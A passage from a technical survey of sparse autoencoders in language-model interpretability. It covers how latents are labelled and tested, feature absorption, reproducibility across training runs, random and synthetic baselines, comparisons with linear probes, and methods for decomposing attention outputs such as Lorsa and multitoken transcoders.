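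The second step is to look at how the latent affects the output. One of Cunningham and colleagues' latents is active almost only on apostrophes. When they ablated it by subtracting its contribution from the residual stream, the token whose logit fell most was "s", as expected after the apostrophe in "let's" or a possessive. But the latent isn't active on all apostrophes. Other latents respond to those in "we'll" and "don't", where a different token comes next. A researcher who looked only at the top examples could easily have labelled the latent "apostrophes", which is too broad.

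The same kind of edit can change several latents at once. On the indirect object task, Cunningham and colleagues ran Pythia-410M on a sentence and on a copy with a different name in it. They then moved chosen latents in the first run to the strengths they had in the second:

$$h' = h + \sum_{i \in F} \big(f_i^{\text{copy}} - f_i\big)\, d_i.$$

Here $F$ is the set of latents they changed. The formula only adds differences, so the reconstruction error stays in the vector. They needed fewer latents than principal components to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the copy. This result begins to explain what the heads write, which the head-by-head account of the task left open.

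The third step is steering with the latent's decoder direction: $h' = h + \alpha d_i$. If the label is right, a positive $\alpha$ should produce more of the concept and a negative one less. When Gao and colleagues set a profanity latent in GPT-2 to negative values, the model produced much less profanity, though it still sometimes copied swear words from the prompt. The Qwen Team used steering to debug a model that had switched to Chinese while answering an English prompt. They ranked the latents active on the faulty response, found a strong one for Chinese text and suppressed it, and the model then answered in English. In another case, they amplified a latent for classical Chinese, and the model continued a modern story in a classical style. These single demonstrations show that a latent can control the output as its label suggests, but not how often that works.

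## Does each latent stand for one concept that the model itself uses?

Being able to label a latent doesn't show that it stands for a concept the model itself uses. People may understand what a latent responds to even if a second training run never produces it, or if the model does nothing with its direction. Whether a latent is interpretable, whether it is reproducible and whether the model computes with it are separate questions, and good evidence on one can leave the others largely unanswered.

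### How researchers score interpretability

In human scoring, a person reads texts on which a latent is active at various strengths and judges whether one explanation covers them. In Bricken and colleagues' 2023 study of a one-layer transformer, one author scored SAE latents and neurons this way, using a 14-point rubric. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. Scoring thousands of latents by hand takes too long, so most later work uses language models as judges.

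*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a yes-or-no version of Cunningham and colleagues' describe-and-predict test. GPT-4o-mini describes each of 200 randomly chosen latents from up to 15 of the texts that activate it most strongly. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then gets the description and 100 new texts, 50 that activate the latent and 50 random ones that don't, and predicts which ones activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives 0.5. BatchTopK latents from the middle of Gemma 2 2B averaged 0.90.

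Scores from different papers are hard to compare. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports an average of only 0.72 on a similar test, but for a different model and for MLP outputs instead of the residual stream. The test is fairly precise within one setup. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran it five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE and got a mean of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004.

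The random texts make the test easy. For example, few of them contain "stop", so labeling the "don't stop" latent "the word stop" barely lowers the score, even though that label is too broad. Because the test starts from the latent's own activations, it also gives little information about how many instances of the concept the latent misses.

### Words that start with S

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured those misses using a concept with undisputed labels, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and recorded the residual stream at the word. For each letter, they trained a probe, a linear classifier fitted to labelled activations, using logistic regression. They then found the SAE latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs matched the probes on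 F1, a score that combines precision (the share of a classifier's detections that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds).

Part of the shortfall comes from feature splitting, where a concept that has one latent in a small dictionary has several narrower latents in a larger one. One SAE for the first layer had a latent for words starting with lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L". This split does little harm, since both latents are easy to find and a classifier that uses both does much better than one that uses either alone.

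Feature absorption is worse because it is hidden. In an SAE for layer 3, latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It is active on most of these words, but not on "short". Latent 1085 is active there instead, and its top examples are all variants of "short". Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe direction for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it is about five times as strong on "short" as latent 6510 is on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

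To check that the model uses this component, Chanin and colleagues ablated latents one at a time on "short" and compared the logit of the correct letter with the average logit of the other letters. Latent 1085, which anyone would have labelled "the word short", had by far the largest effect. The effect disappeared when they removed the S direction from the latent's contribution before ablating it, so the model was using that direction to identify the first letter.

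Training produces this because one combined latent is sparser than two separate ones. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $q$ the direction for everything else about "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. On "short" the vector is $p + q$. Two separate latents would each have strength 1, for an L1 penalty of $2\lambda$. A single latent with decoder direction $(p+q)/\sqrt2$ can rebuild the vector at strength $\sqrt2$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. The general "starts with S" latent then has to be inactive on "short", or the reconstruction would include $p$ twice. With TopK, the gain is a free slot for another latent. Reconstruction is perfect either way, so the reconstruction error can't reveal the problem.

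The argument assumes only that one feature always occurs with another. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this using four synthetic features with orthogonal directions. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when the second occurred only with the first.

They also defined an absorption rate, which is the share of words classified correctly by the probe on which all of a letter's own latents are inactive while one other latent clearly carries the letter, as judged by ablation. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. The rate probably underestimates absorption because it omits cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent is active but weaker than usual. It also can't be used after layer 17 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, because by then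 attention has copied the letter to a later position and ablations at the word have little effect.

Matryoshka training removes most of the absorption that this test detects. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 40 active latents per token, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. Their SAE needed an average of one latent per letter, compared with three for BatchTopK. But it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train.

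The evidence that Matryoshka SAEs are also better at erasing chosen concepts now looks weaker. It came from two tests that ablate the latents most associated with a concept and measure the effect on classifiers. The first checks whether ablation removes a false association, such as the one between nurses and women. The second checks whether it damages only the intended classifier. Chanin found that scores on both tests can fall as an SAE trains. On synthetic data with known features, the first test ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. The absorption result doesn't depend on either test.

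### Do two training runs find the same latents?

If a dictionary lists the model's own features, retraining it from different random weights should give roughly the same list. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. Because the order of latents is arbitrary, they used a standard matching algorithm to pair each latent with one in the other SAE, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

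Two runs of an SAE with about 33,000 latents, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. Across nine runs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. The unshared latents scored lower for interpretability on average, but many had good descriptions. One that was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases had an interpretability score of 0.87 but no close counterpart in the other run. A single dictionary therefore misses many latents that people would find meaningful.

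In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) asked what the irreproducible latents are. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on the residual stream of GPT-2. On average, a latent's decoder direction reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, again with a cutoff of 0.7. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the dictionaries were smaller and the encoder directions didn't have to match.

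Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The table gives the percentages of latents that were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs) and unstable (reappearing in at most 5%), for SAEs with similar numbers of active latents.

| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
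| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The older L1 design is the most reproducible but has the worst reconstructions. More training doesn't eliminate the instability in TopK, where the share of unstable latents levelled off at around 8% even with 10 billion tokens.

The unstable latents also matter less to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of latents from the reconstruction and put the result back into GPT-2. Removing stable latents did far more damage, even though they removed four unstable latents for every stable one to allow for the unstable ones being active less often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, so many unstable latents seem to respond to fragments of spelling.

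They don't think the unstable latents are just noise, though, because the individual directions change from run to run but together cover much the same subspace. A synthetic test shows how this can happen, using 80 features that pointed in general directions in a 32-dimensional space and 20 more that all lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, while latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions can cover a plane about equally well, and the random starting weights determine which set training finds. The test makes this explanation plausible for GPT-2 but doesn't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

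The latents an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion for shared latents. The shared fraction rose from 2% to 17% to 29% for BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, and from 28% to 47% for an L1 SAE. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so a researcher who stops training when reconstruction stops improving may have a dictionary that would still change a lot with more data.

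This experiment measures agreement with one larger run, not agreement between seeds. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries. This suggests that the SAEs started from the same random weights. If so, runs with different seeds might agree even less.

A method can easily give reproducible results without finding interpretable features. Principal components are the same every time, apart from their signs, but most are hard to interpret. A latent that reappears across random seeds has passed a useful check, but it could still reflect something about the text or the training method that the model never uses.

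### Random networks and random directions

One way to test this is to train an SAE on a transformer that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this in 2025 with randomly initialized transformers, and the latents still got plausible automatic descriptions. Even with random weights, the residual stream depends on which tokens are in the text, so a latent can respond to one word or a group of words. Its label can therefore describe the text without describing anything the network computes.

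Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights and again found high description scores. But most of the stable latents disappeared, and unstable ones dominated. A trained network could therefore be distinguished from a random one by agreement between seeds, but not by description scores.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. One baseline freezes the decoder directions at random values, and another does the same with the encoder directions. A "soft-frozen" baseline trains the decoder directions but keeps their cosine similarity with their random starting values at 0.8 or more. If the usual tests measure whether an SAE has found the model's features, all of these baselines should do badly on them.

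The soft-frozen SAEs did almost as well as ordinary ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL, a test of causal editing. RAVEL swaps latent values between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo" so that the model places Paris in Japan, and checks that other facts about Paris, such as its language, don't change.

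This baseline is less random than "near random" suggests, however. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that point. This leaves a lot of room to learn in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fully frozen baselines are the stricter test, and the gap between them and trained SAEs is wider. At 160 active latents, a trained JumpReLU SAE explained 85% of the variance, compared with 58% for a frozen decoder and 60% for a frozen encoder. On RAVEL, frozen decoders scored 0.57 to 0.62.

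Some of the strict results still raise doubts about SAEs. With 225 active latents, a BatchTopK SAE with a completely random decoder scored 0.70 at single-latent concept detection, the same as the fully trained SAE. Its encoder was still trained, so its latents could respond to real concepts even though their decoder directions were arbitrary. About 30% of latents with random encoder directions scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with more than 70,000 latents, some will match a given concept by chance. They present these results as a criticism of the tests and leave open whether SAEs can find the model's features.

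### Tests with known answers

A more direct test needs data for which researchers know the right features. The indirect object task provides this for a small part of a real model, because researchers understand fairly well that GPT-2 small needs to know which names occur and in which positions. In 2024, Makelov, Lange and Nanda used this information as labels to build a supervised dictionary for the task and compared SAEs with it. The SAE latents were interpretable, but editing them controlled the model's answer less well than editing the supervised directions.

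With synthetic data, researchers know every true feature and can check which ones an SAE recovers. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 random feature directions, with 20 features active at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and L0. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features, with BatchTopK finding 3 of the 3,200. Surprisingly, TopK recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as is likely in language, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common features.

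This test may be harder than decomposing a real residual stream. Two random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical dot product of about 0.1, so 20 active features of strength 1 add interference of about $0.1 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 0.45$ to the reading of any other feature. On a typical input, roughly 40 inactive features would have readings above 1, twice the number of active features. Even an encoder with the correct directions would have trouble identifying the active ones.

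*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a milder and more realistic setup, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at once. By the same calculation, the interference is about 0.2 of a typical feature's strength. Many features form hierarchies, as "dog" and "animal" do, and some tend to occur together. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because a real dictionary is probably also smaller than the number of features in the model.

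They matched each latent with the closest true feature and scored it as a detector of that feature. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 of about 0.88. Logistic-regression probes on the same vectors averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features. The probes should do better because they learned from labels, but the gap shows that the information was there in linear form and the SAEs failed to isolate it. Every feature was a direction by construction, so this failure can't be explained by features not being simple directions, as defenders of SAEs sometimes argue for language models.

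SynthSAEBench may also explain why stronger solvers haven't produced better latents. These solvers may lower reconstruction error by using accidental overlaps between features. Matching-pursuit SAEs had the best reconstructions but recovered features poorly. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features, these SAEs explained more variance while their latents got worse.

### Concepts that need more than one direction

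In real models, some features probably aren't single directions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, and that some models use this circle to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced points on a circle in a plane. An SAE can give each day its own latent that points at it. Exactly one latent is active for each day, the reconstruction is perfect, and all seven latents have obvious labels. Training the SAE again might well produce the same seven latents. But to add two days, the model has to rotate the point by about 103 degrees, which requires both coordinates of the plane. No single latent represents the circle, and nothing in the dictionary indicates that the seven latents belong together or what order they go in.

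A concept that varies continuously makes this worse, because the SAE must divide a curve or surface into pieces with no natural boundaries. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, as reported by Gerasimov and colleagues, argued in 2026 that such a concept can have several equally valid sets of latents. On this view, we should expect some disagreement between seeds. The goal would be to find the subspace, and the individual latents would be one arbitrary way to describe it.

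### What the reconstruction error contains

The reconstruction error contains whatever a dictionary omits, which may include information the model depends on. In the synthetic tests, much of the error came from rare features that had no latent. If missing features were the only source of error in language models, enlarging the dictionary would keep reducing the error. A linear map from the activation should also predict much of the error, since each missing feature would be a direction in the activation.

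*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied the error vector, which is the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct. A linear map could predict about half of it from the original activation. The other half seems to be different in kind, because it contained fewer features that an SAE had yet to learn, and SAEs trained on it did worse. It still accounted for a proportional share of the drop in the model's performance when reconstructions replaced the original activations. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones, which suggests that size alone won't remove the error.

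Multi-dimensional features and the limits of the encoder could both contribute to this nonlinear part, but nobody has shown how much each contributes. For now, an explanation built only from latents leaves out some of what the model uses. For this reason, researchers often add the error back unchanged when they run ablations, as Chanin and colleagues did in the spelling experiments.

### Latents against simple probes

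For most practical uses, a latent only has to do a job better than a simpler tool would, even if it isn't a true feature of the model. The usual comparison is with a probe.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) collected tests for this and related purposes into what became the standard suite. Its basic probing test picks the one or few latents that best separate examples with and without a concept, then trains a classifier on just those. A later version uses 113 datasets instead of 5. Chanin found it the most reliable test of SAE quality in the suite. On a Gemma Scope SAE, one latent gave an average accuracy of 76% and five gave 80%. Small differences were hard to detect even with this test. Of 34 measures that Chanin applied to four variants of the Matryoshka design, only seven distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. Many published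 claims that one SAE design is slightly better than another may therefore reflect noise.

A latent's strength is calculated from $h$, so a probe that reads latents can't have more information than one that reads $h$ directly. It could still do better if the dictionary had already separated the relevant concepts, because it could then learn from fewer or noisier labels. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues looked for such an advantage with scarce data, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data. According to Chanin, plain logistic regression did better than SAE probes in all these conditions. In the same year, Wu, Arora and colleagues reported that SAEs were also worse for steering than prompting or a direction calculated from the difference between two average activations.

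These results changed research priorities. In a 2025 report, for example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it was moving away from SAE research after finding that SAEs also did worse than simple methods on a safety-relevant detection task.

The main reply from defenders of SAEs is summed up in the title of a 2025 paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. To train a probe, researchers must first think of a concept and collect labelled examples. An SAE needs no labels and returns thousands of candidate concepts, including some that nobody would have thought to look for. Comparisons that use concepts chosen in advance don't measure this ability. The same group had already used SAEs to generate hypotheses from data.

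The reply is fair, and it limits what the negative results mean. For detecting a known danger, such as a harmful request, the evidence favours a probe, especially since absorption can leave a convincing latent inactive on cases that matter. SAEs only partly meet the requirements for discovery. A single run misses many interpretable latents that other runs find, and even latents from a network with random weights can have good descriptions. A latent is therefore best treated as a hypothesis. Researchers can check whether it reappears with other seeds, collect new examples of the concept it suggests, and intervene on the model to see whether the direction affects its behaviour. If the concept passes these checks, they can train a probe for it.

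## How can what attention writes be split into features?

A latent in a residual-stream SAE shows how strongly a concept is present at a token, but not how it got there, because the SAE's only input is the sum of everything the model has written at that position. Suppose a latent at the final "to" of the indirect object sentence means "Mary comes next" and has strength 2. The SAE would receive the same vector whether one head wrote all of it or two heads wrote half each. The latent also doesn't show which token the information came from, because each head's output is a sum over earlier tokens.

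A researcher can train a dictionary on what an attention layer writes, before the layer adds it to the stream. A researcher could also save every component's output and apply the encoder of a residual-stream latent to each one, but that latent comes from a dictionary trained on the whole stream, where one layer's attention output may be only a small part.

### Keeping the heads apart

Before head $j$ writes to the stream at position $t$, it gathers values from earlier tokens into a short vector:

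$$z_j = \sum_{s \le t} A^{j}_{t,s}\, W_V^{j} h_s.$$

The output matrix $W_O$ then maps the vectors of all the heads into the residual stream, where they share the same coordinates. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained their SAEs on the vectors before this mapping, concatenating the $z_j$ of all heads in a layer (12 × 64 = 768 numbers for GPT-2 small). They used one SAE per layer instead of one per head so that a latent could capture something several heads produce together.

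Since each head has its own 64 coordinates, a latent's encoder direction $w_i$ splits into one piece $w_{i,j}$ per head. Leaving out the biases, the latent's strength before the ReLU is

$$\sum_j w_{i,j} \cdot z_j = \sum_j \sum_{s \le t} A^{j}_{t,s}\; w_{i,j} \cdot \big(W_V^{j} h_s\big).$$

Each term on the right is the contribution of one head from one source token. Kissane and colleagues call this direct feature attribution. Suppose head 1 attends to "board" with weight 0.8, and the value there has a dot product of 5 with the encoder piece, so the contribution is 0.8 × 5 = 4. If head 2 adds 0.5 from "board" and 0.5 from "black", the latent has strength 5, with 80% coming from head 1 and 90% from "board". The calculation takes the attention weights as given, so it shows what a head copied but not why it attended to that token.

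The decoder gives a second measure that doesn't depend on the prompt. A head's share of a latent is the length of that head's piece of the latent's decoder direction, divided by the sum of the lengths of all the heads' pieces.

On GPT-2 small, these SAEs used between 3 and 21 active latents per token, depending on the layer. Replacing one layer's output with its reconstruction avoided 76% to 99% of the increase in loss caused by setting that output to zero. Residual-stream SAEs often score higher on this measure, but the scores aren't comparable, because setting the residual stream to zero raises the loss much more. Two of the paper's authors looked at 30 random latents per layer and found a clear explanation for 80% of them on average. The figures for single layers are rough; the lowest, 60% for layer 8, has a confidence interval from 41% to 77%.

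### What the latents respond to

Kissane and colleagues found three families of latents in every model they studied. The first is induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence as it went before. In a two-layer model, they found a latent that is active on a token if "board" followed that token earlier in the text. After "blackboard", for example, it is active on the next "black". One head accounted for 94% of the variance in the latent's activation strength, and when the latent was strongly active, nearly all of the signal came from earlier "board" tokens.

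Predicting "board" as the next token isn't enough to activate the latent. It was inactive on a sentence about fingernails on a chalkboard, cut off after "chalk", even though the model confidently predicted "board". Adding "chalkboard" earlier in the same sentence activated it.

They then searched the same dictionary for similar latents and found 586 that mostly belonged to this head. Of these, 450 passed an automatic test for induction, each on its own token, compared with 3 of 500 control latents. If a model needs a separate latent for every token it can repeat, a dictionary has to be very wide just to cover induction.

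The second family tracks local context. One such latent is active inside questions that start with "Which" and raises the probability of a question mark. Three heads each explained more than 10% of the latent's variance, so studying only one of them would have missed part of how it is computed. The third family tracks the topic of a longer passage, such as pets, and one head can do this by attending to earlier words like "dog" and "veterinary". GPT-2 small also had latents for counting upwards, for suppressing a word that had already occurred, and for predicting "half" after a number followed by "and a".

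### How many jobs a head has

Kissane and colleagues studied what each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads does by inspecting the ten latents in which that head had the largest decoder share. All ten latents were closely related for only 14 heads. The researchers concluded that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things.

That figure includes eight borderline heads with only one or two latents that didn't fit and four with exactly two clear roles. Without them, 118 heads (82%) were firmly polysemantic. The count also depends on what qualifies as one job. All ten latents of head 5.10 (layer 5, head 10, counting from zero) track the topic of a text, but the annotator called the head polysemantic because the topics were unrelated. One could also say that tracking the topic is a single job.

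Judging by its SAE latents, head 10.2 appeared to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also to complete web addresses. To check this without an SAE, they ablated each head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating head 10.2 had the largest effect on both tasks.

The latents also helped distinguish two induction heads that had looked redundant. Head 5.1's latents seemed to need a match of at least two tokens before continuing a sequence, while head 5.5's often needed only one. Kissane and colleagues edited real examples with longer matches so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the token that should come next fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

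### Before or after "and"

The 2022 study of the indirect object task did not determine what information about the repeated name's position the stronger of its two signals contained. The signal could have encoded, for example, the distance between the name's two mentions or the name's place in the sentence.

Kissane and colleagues looked for the signal in layer 5, which contains induction heads that help create it. They ablated the layer's latents one at a time at the second mention of the repeated name. Hundreds of latents were active there on at least some sentences, but only three reduced the logit difference by more than 0.2 on average when ablated. All three respond to repeated tokens, and which of them matters depends on whether the token first appeared before or after "and". In "Mary and John … John", the signal would be that the repeated name first appeared after "and".

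To test this, they replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second mention with outputs from altered sentences. In one version, they changed every name and added text at the start and between the two mentions, keeping only the repeated name's position relative to "and". The model retained 93% of the logit difference, measured against setting these outputs to zero. In the other version, they changed only "and" to "alongside", and the model retained 43%.

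The first result rules out distance and absolute position as the main signal. The second shows that the word "and" matters, although 43% is still a lot. That version kept the same names, so the weaker signal about the name's identity remained, and "alongside" may work partly like "and". All the test sentences join the names with "and", so the model may use other cues in sentences with a different structure.

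They couldn't describe the rest of the circuit the same way. Replacing attention outputs with reconstructions worked well on this task in layers 1 to 6, but caused noticeable errors in layer 0 and in layers 7 to 11, where the S-inhibition heads and name movers are. They suspect the late layers use many rare latents for particular names, which an SAE has few chances to learn.

### Attention superposition

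The functions of an attention layer might share heads, much as features can share neurons. Under this hypothesis, called attention superposition, a layer spreads one function over several heads and uses each head for several functions.

Two heads could together copy a feature from token X alone, even though neither head attends only to X. Suppose head 1 attends half to X and half to token Y, and head 2 attends half to Y and half to the first token of the text, whose value is close to zero. If both heads copy the same feature but head 2 writes it with the opposite sign, the contributions from Y cancel and the one from X remains. Each head can also use its attention to Y to write other features in other directions.

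Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that five such functions can fit into two heads of a toy model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term superposition for layers whose functions outnumber the heads they are spread over. In real models, a layer could spread one function over several heads without meeting this definition.

Their own results are good evidence for the spreading across heads. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces that could each span all the heads in a layer. In the second layer, ablating one piece of the query matrix strongly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had been attending to them, while ablating the other query pieces made hardly any difference.

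The heads involved seemed to copy from largely different subspaces of the residual stream, though Bushnaq and colleagues call this evidence weak. If the heads do copy from different subspaces, the model may use several because one head can copy at most $d_{\text{head}}$ dimensions, and several with similar attention patterns can move more information about the previous token. That would explain the spread across heads without superposition in the stricter sense.

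### Replacing a layer with thousands of simpler heads

An attention-output SAE has to describe each latent as a mixture of the original heads. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, instead trained a new attention layer, called Lorsa, to imitate the old one. Each of its heads reads a single direction $v_i$ from the residual stream and writes a single direction $d_i$. Its strength at position $t$ is

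$$g_i(t) = \sum_{s \le t} A^{i}_{t,s}\,(v_i \cdot h_s),$$

where $A^i$ is a learned attention pattern. The layer's output is the sum of $g_i(t)\,d_i$ over the $K$ strongest heads, as in a TopK SAE. Training minimizes the squared difference from the original layer's output. Each term in the sum gives the contribution of one source token, and there is only one attention pattern to inspect.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
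|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate attention patterns | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |

As the third row shows, the heads aren't fully independent, because groups of 64 or 128 share one QK circuit and therefore one attention pattern. He and colleagues tried smaller QK circuits, which would have allowed more separate patterns for the same number of parameters, but performance dropped sharply once a circuit had fewer dimensions than an original head's. The shared circuits do learn a little that is new. With the original QK weights frozen, 12.4% of the variance remained unexplained, compared with 11.3% when the weights were learned from scratch.

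Many Lorsa heads resemble narrower versions of known heads. One in Pythia-160M does induction only for the word "you", and its output comes about equally from two of the original induction heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, three arithmetic heads copy information about the first number in the prompt "36+62=" to the final position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Another three heads identify 62 in a similar way.

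He and colleagues also measured how many original heads it takes to account for 90% of a Lorsa head's output in Pythia-160M. About half of the Lorsa heads needed one, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. The main text says that 25% are spread across several heads, perhaps counting only this last group. So attention superposition, if that is the right name for it, is common but far from universal.

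In automated tests, Lorsa heads were about as interpretable as attention-output SAE latents, with 6 wins, 3 losses and 15 ties. However, most Lorsa heads were inactive, and the shared QK circuits make it harder to treat each head as a separate unit. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the group that developed Lorsa has since combined it with transcoders for the MLPs, so that attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B can include attention units as nodes.

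### Multitoken transcoders

Anthropic's interpretability team also tried to train a wide replacement layer. Some of its heads were interpretable, but the team couldn't get the training to work well enough and moved on to simpler experiments. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe the results and ask readers to treat them like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting.

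Their main tool is the multitoken transcoder, which keeps the attention patterns of the original heads and learns how to combine them. An encoder computes a strength $f_i(h_s)$ for each latent at each source token. Each latent also has a head loading vector $\ell_i$, with one number per original head. The latent's strength at the destination is

$$g_i(t) = \sum_{s \le t} \Big(\sum_j \ell_{i,j}\, A^{j}_{t,s}\Big) f_i(h_s),$$

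and a decoder turns these strengths into a prediction of the attention output. The loadings can be negative. In the two-head example above, a loading of 1 for head 1 and −1 for head 2 gives a latent that attends to X and ignores Y. An optional extra pattern, in which every token attends only to itself, lets the transcoder imitate the MLP as well.

Transcoders with 100,000 latents were trained on an 18-layer model. One latent attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. Induction latents relied mainly on the known induction heads, and many of them had nearly identical loading vectors.

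Researchers tested for attention superposition by training a version in which each latent could use only one head. This version needed two to four times as many active latents to reach the same error. Some loss was to be expected, since a latent that can combine heads is at least as flexible as one that can't. But the single-head latents also looked worse and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. If single heads were the natural units, the restriction should have made the latents cleaner.

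The loading vectors also give evidence about how much information one attention function moves. Some functions need to copy only one direction, such as one that makes "mind" likely after "in" when "keep" appears earlier in the text, while induction has to copy many. Jermyn and colleagues found that clusters of latents with similar loadings ranged smoothly in size. Two distinct types of function should have produced many small clusters and a few large ones.

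Attention functions may also extend across layers. An SAE trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active latents as two separate SAEs to reach the same error. But this could happen without any shared function, because both sets of values come from the same residual stream. A feature that persists from layer 4 to layer 10 can appear in both sets even if the two layers use it differently.

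Each latent in a multitoken transcoder has fixed head loadings and a visible strength at both the source and the destination, which is an advantage over attention-output SAEs. Multitoken transcoders are less convenient to train because they need whole texts instead of single token positions. They also can't be used to explain the attention patterns, which are taken from the original model.

### Why so many attention latents die

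Lorsa and attention-output SAEs both end up with many dead units. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) link this to how attention outputs vary. These outputs have as many coordinates as the residual stream, but most of their variation lies in fewer directions.

Their measure is the effective rank. Take the singular values of the centred activations, which measure how much the activations vary along each principal direction, and divide them by their sum to get fractions $p_k$. The effective rank is

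$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big).$$

The effective rank of a set of activations is 4 if they vary equally along four directions, and close to 1 if one of those directions dominates. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the attention output had an effective rank of about 2,500 out of 4,096 dimensions, or roughly 60%, compared with around 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Keeping the top 39% of directions in the attention output was enough to recover 99% of the loss, while MLP outputs and the residual stream needed over 95% of their directions.

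Attention outputs had a lower effective rank than MLP outputs in every example, but not always a lower one than the residual stream. In the middle layer of Qwen3-4B, the attention output's effective rank was 1,122, compared with 990 for the residual stream.

Much of the compression comes from the output matrix $W_O$, which shrinks many of the directions in the combined head outputs. Each head can write to at most $d_{\text{head}}$ dimensions. In a standard transformer, these dimensions add up to exactly the width of the stream, so any overlap between heads leaves some directions unused.

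This could produce dead latents because an SAE starts with random encoder directions, many of which point largely into parts of the space where the activations hardly vary. The corresponding latents then have small outputs, so TopK may never select them. In SAEs with 32,768 latents and 64 active per token, 55% of latents died on the middle layer's attention output and 8% on its residual stream.

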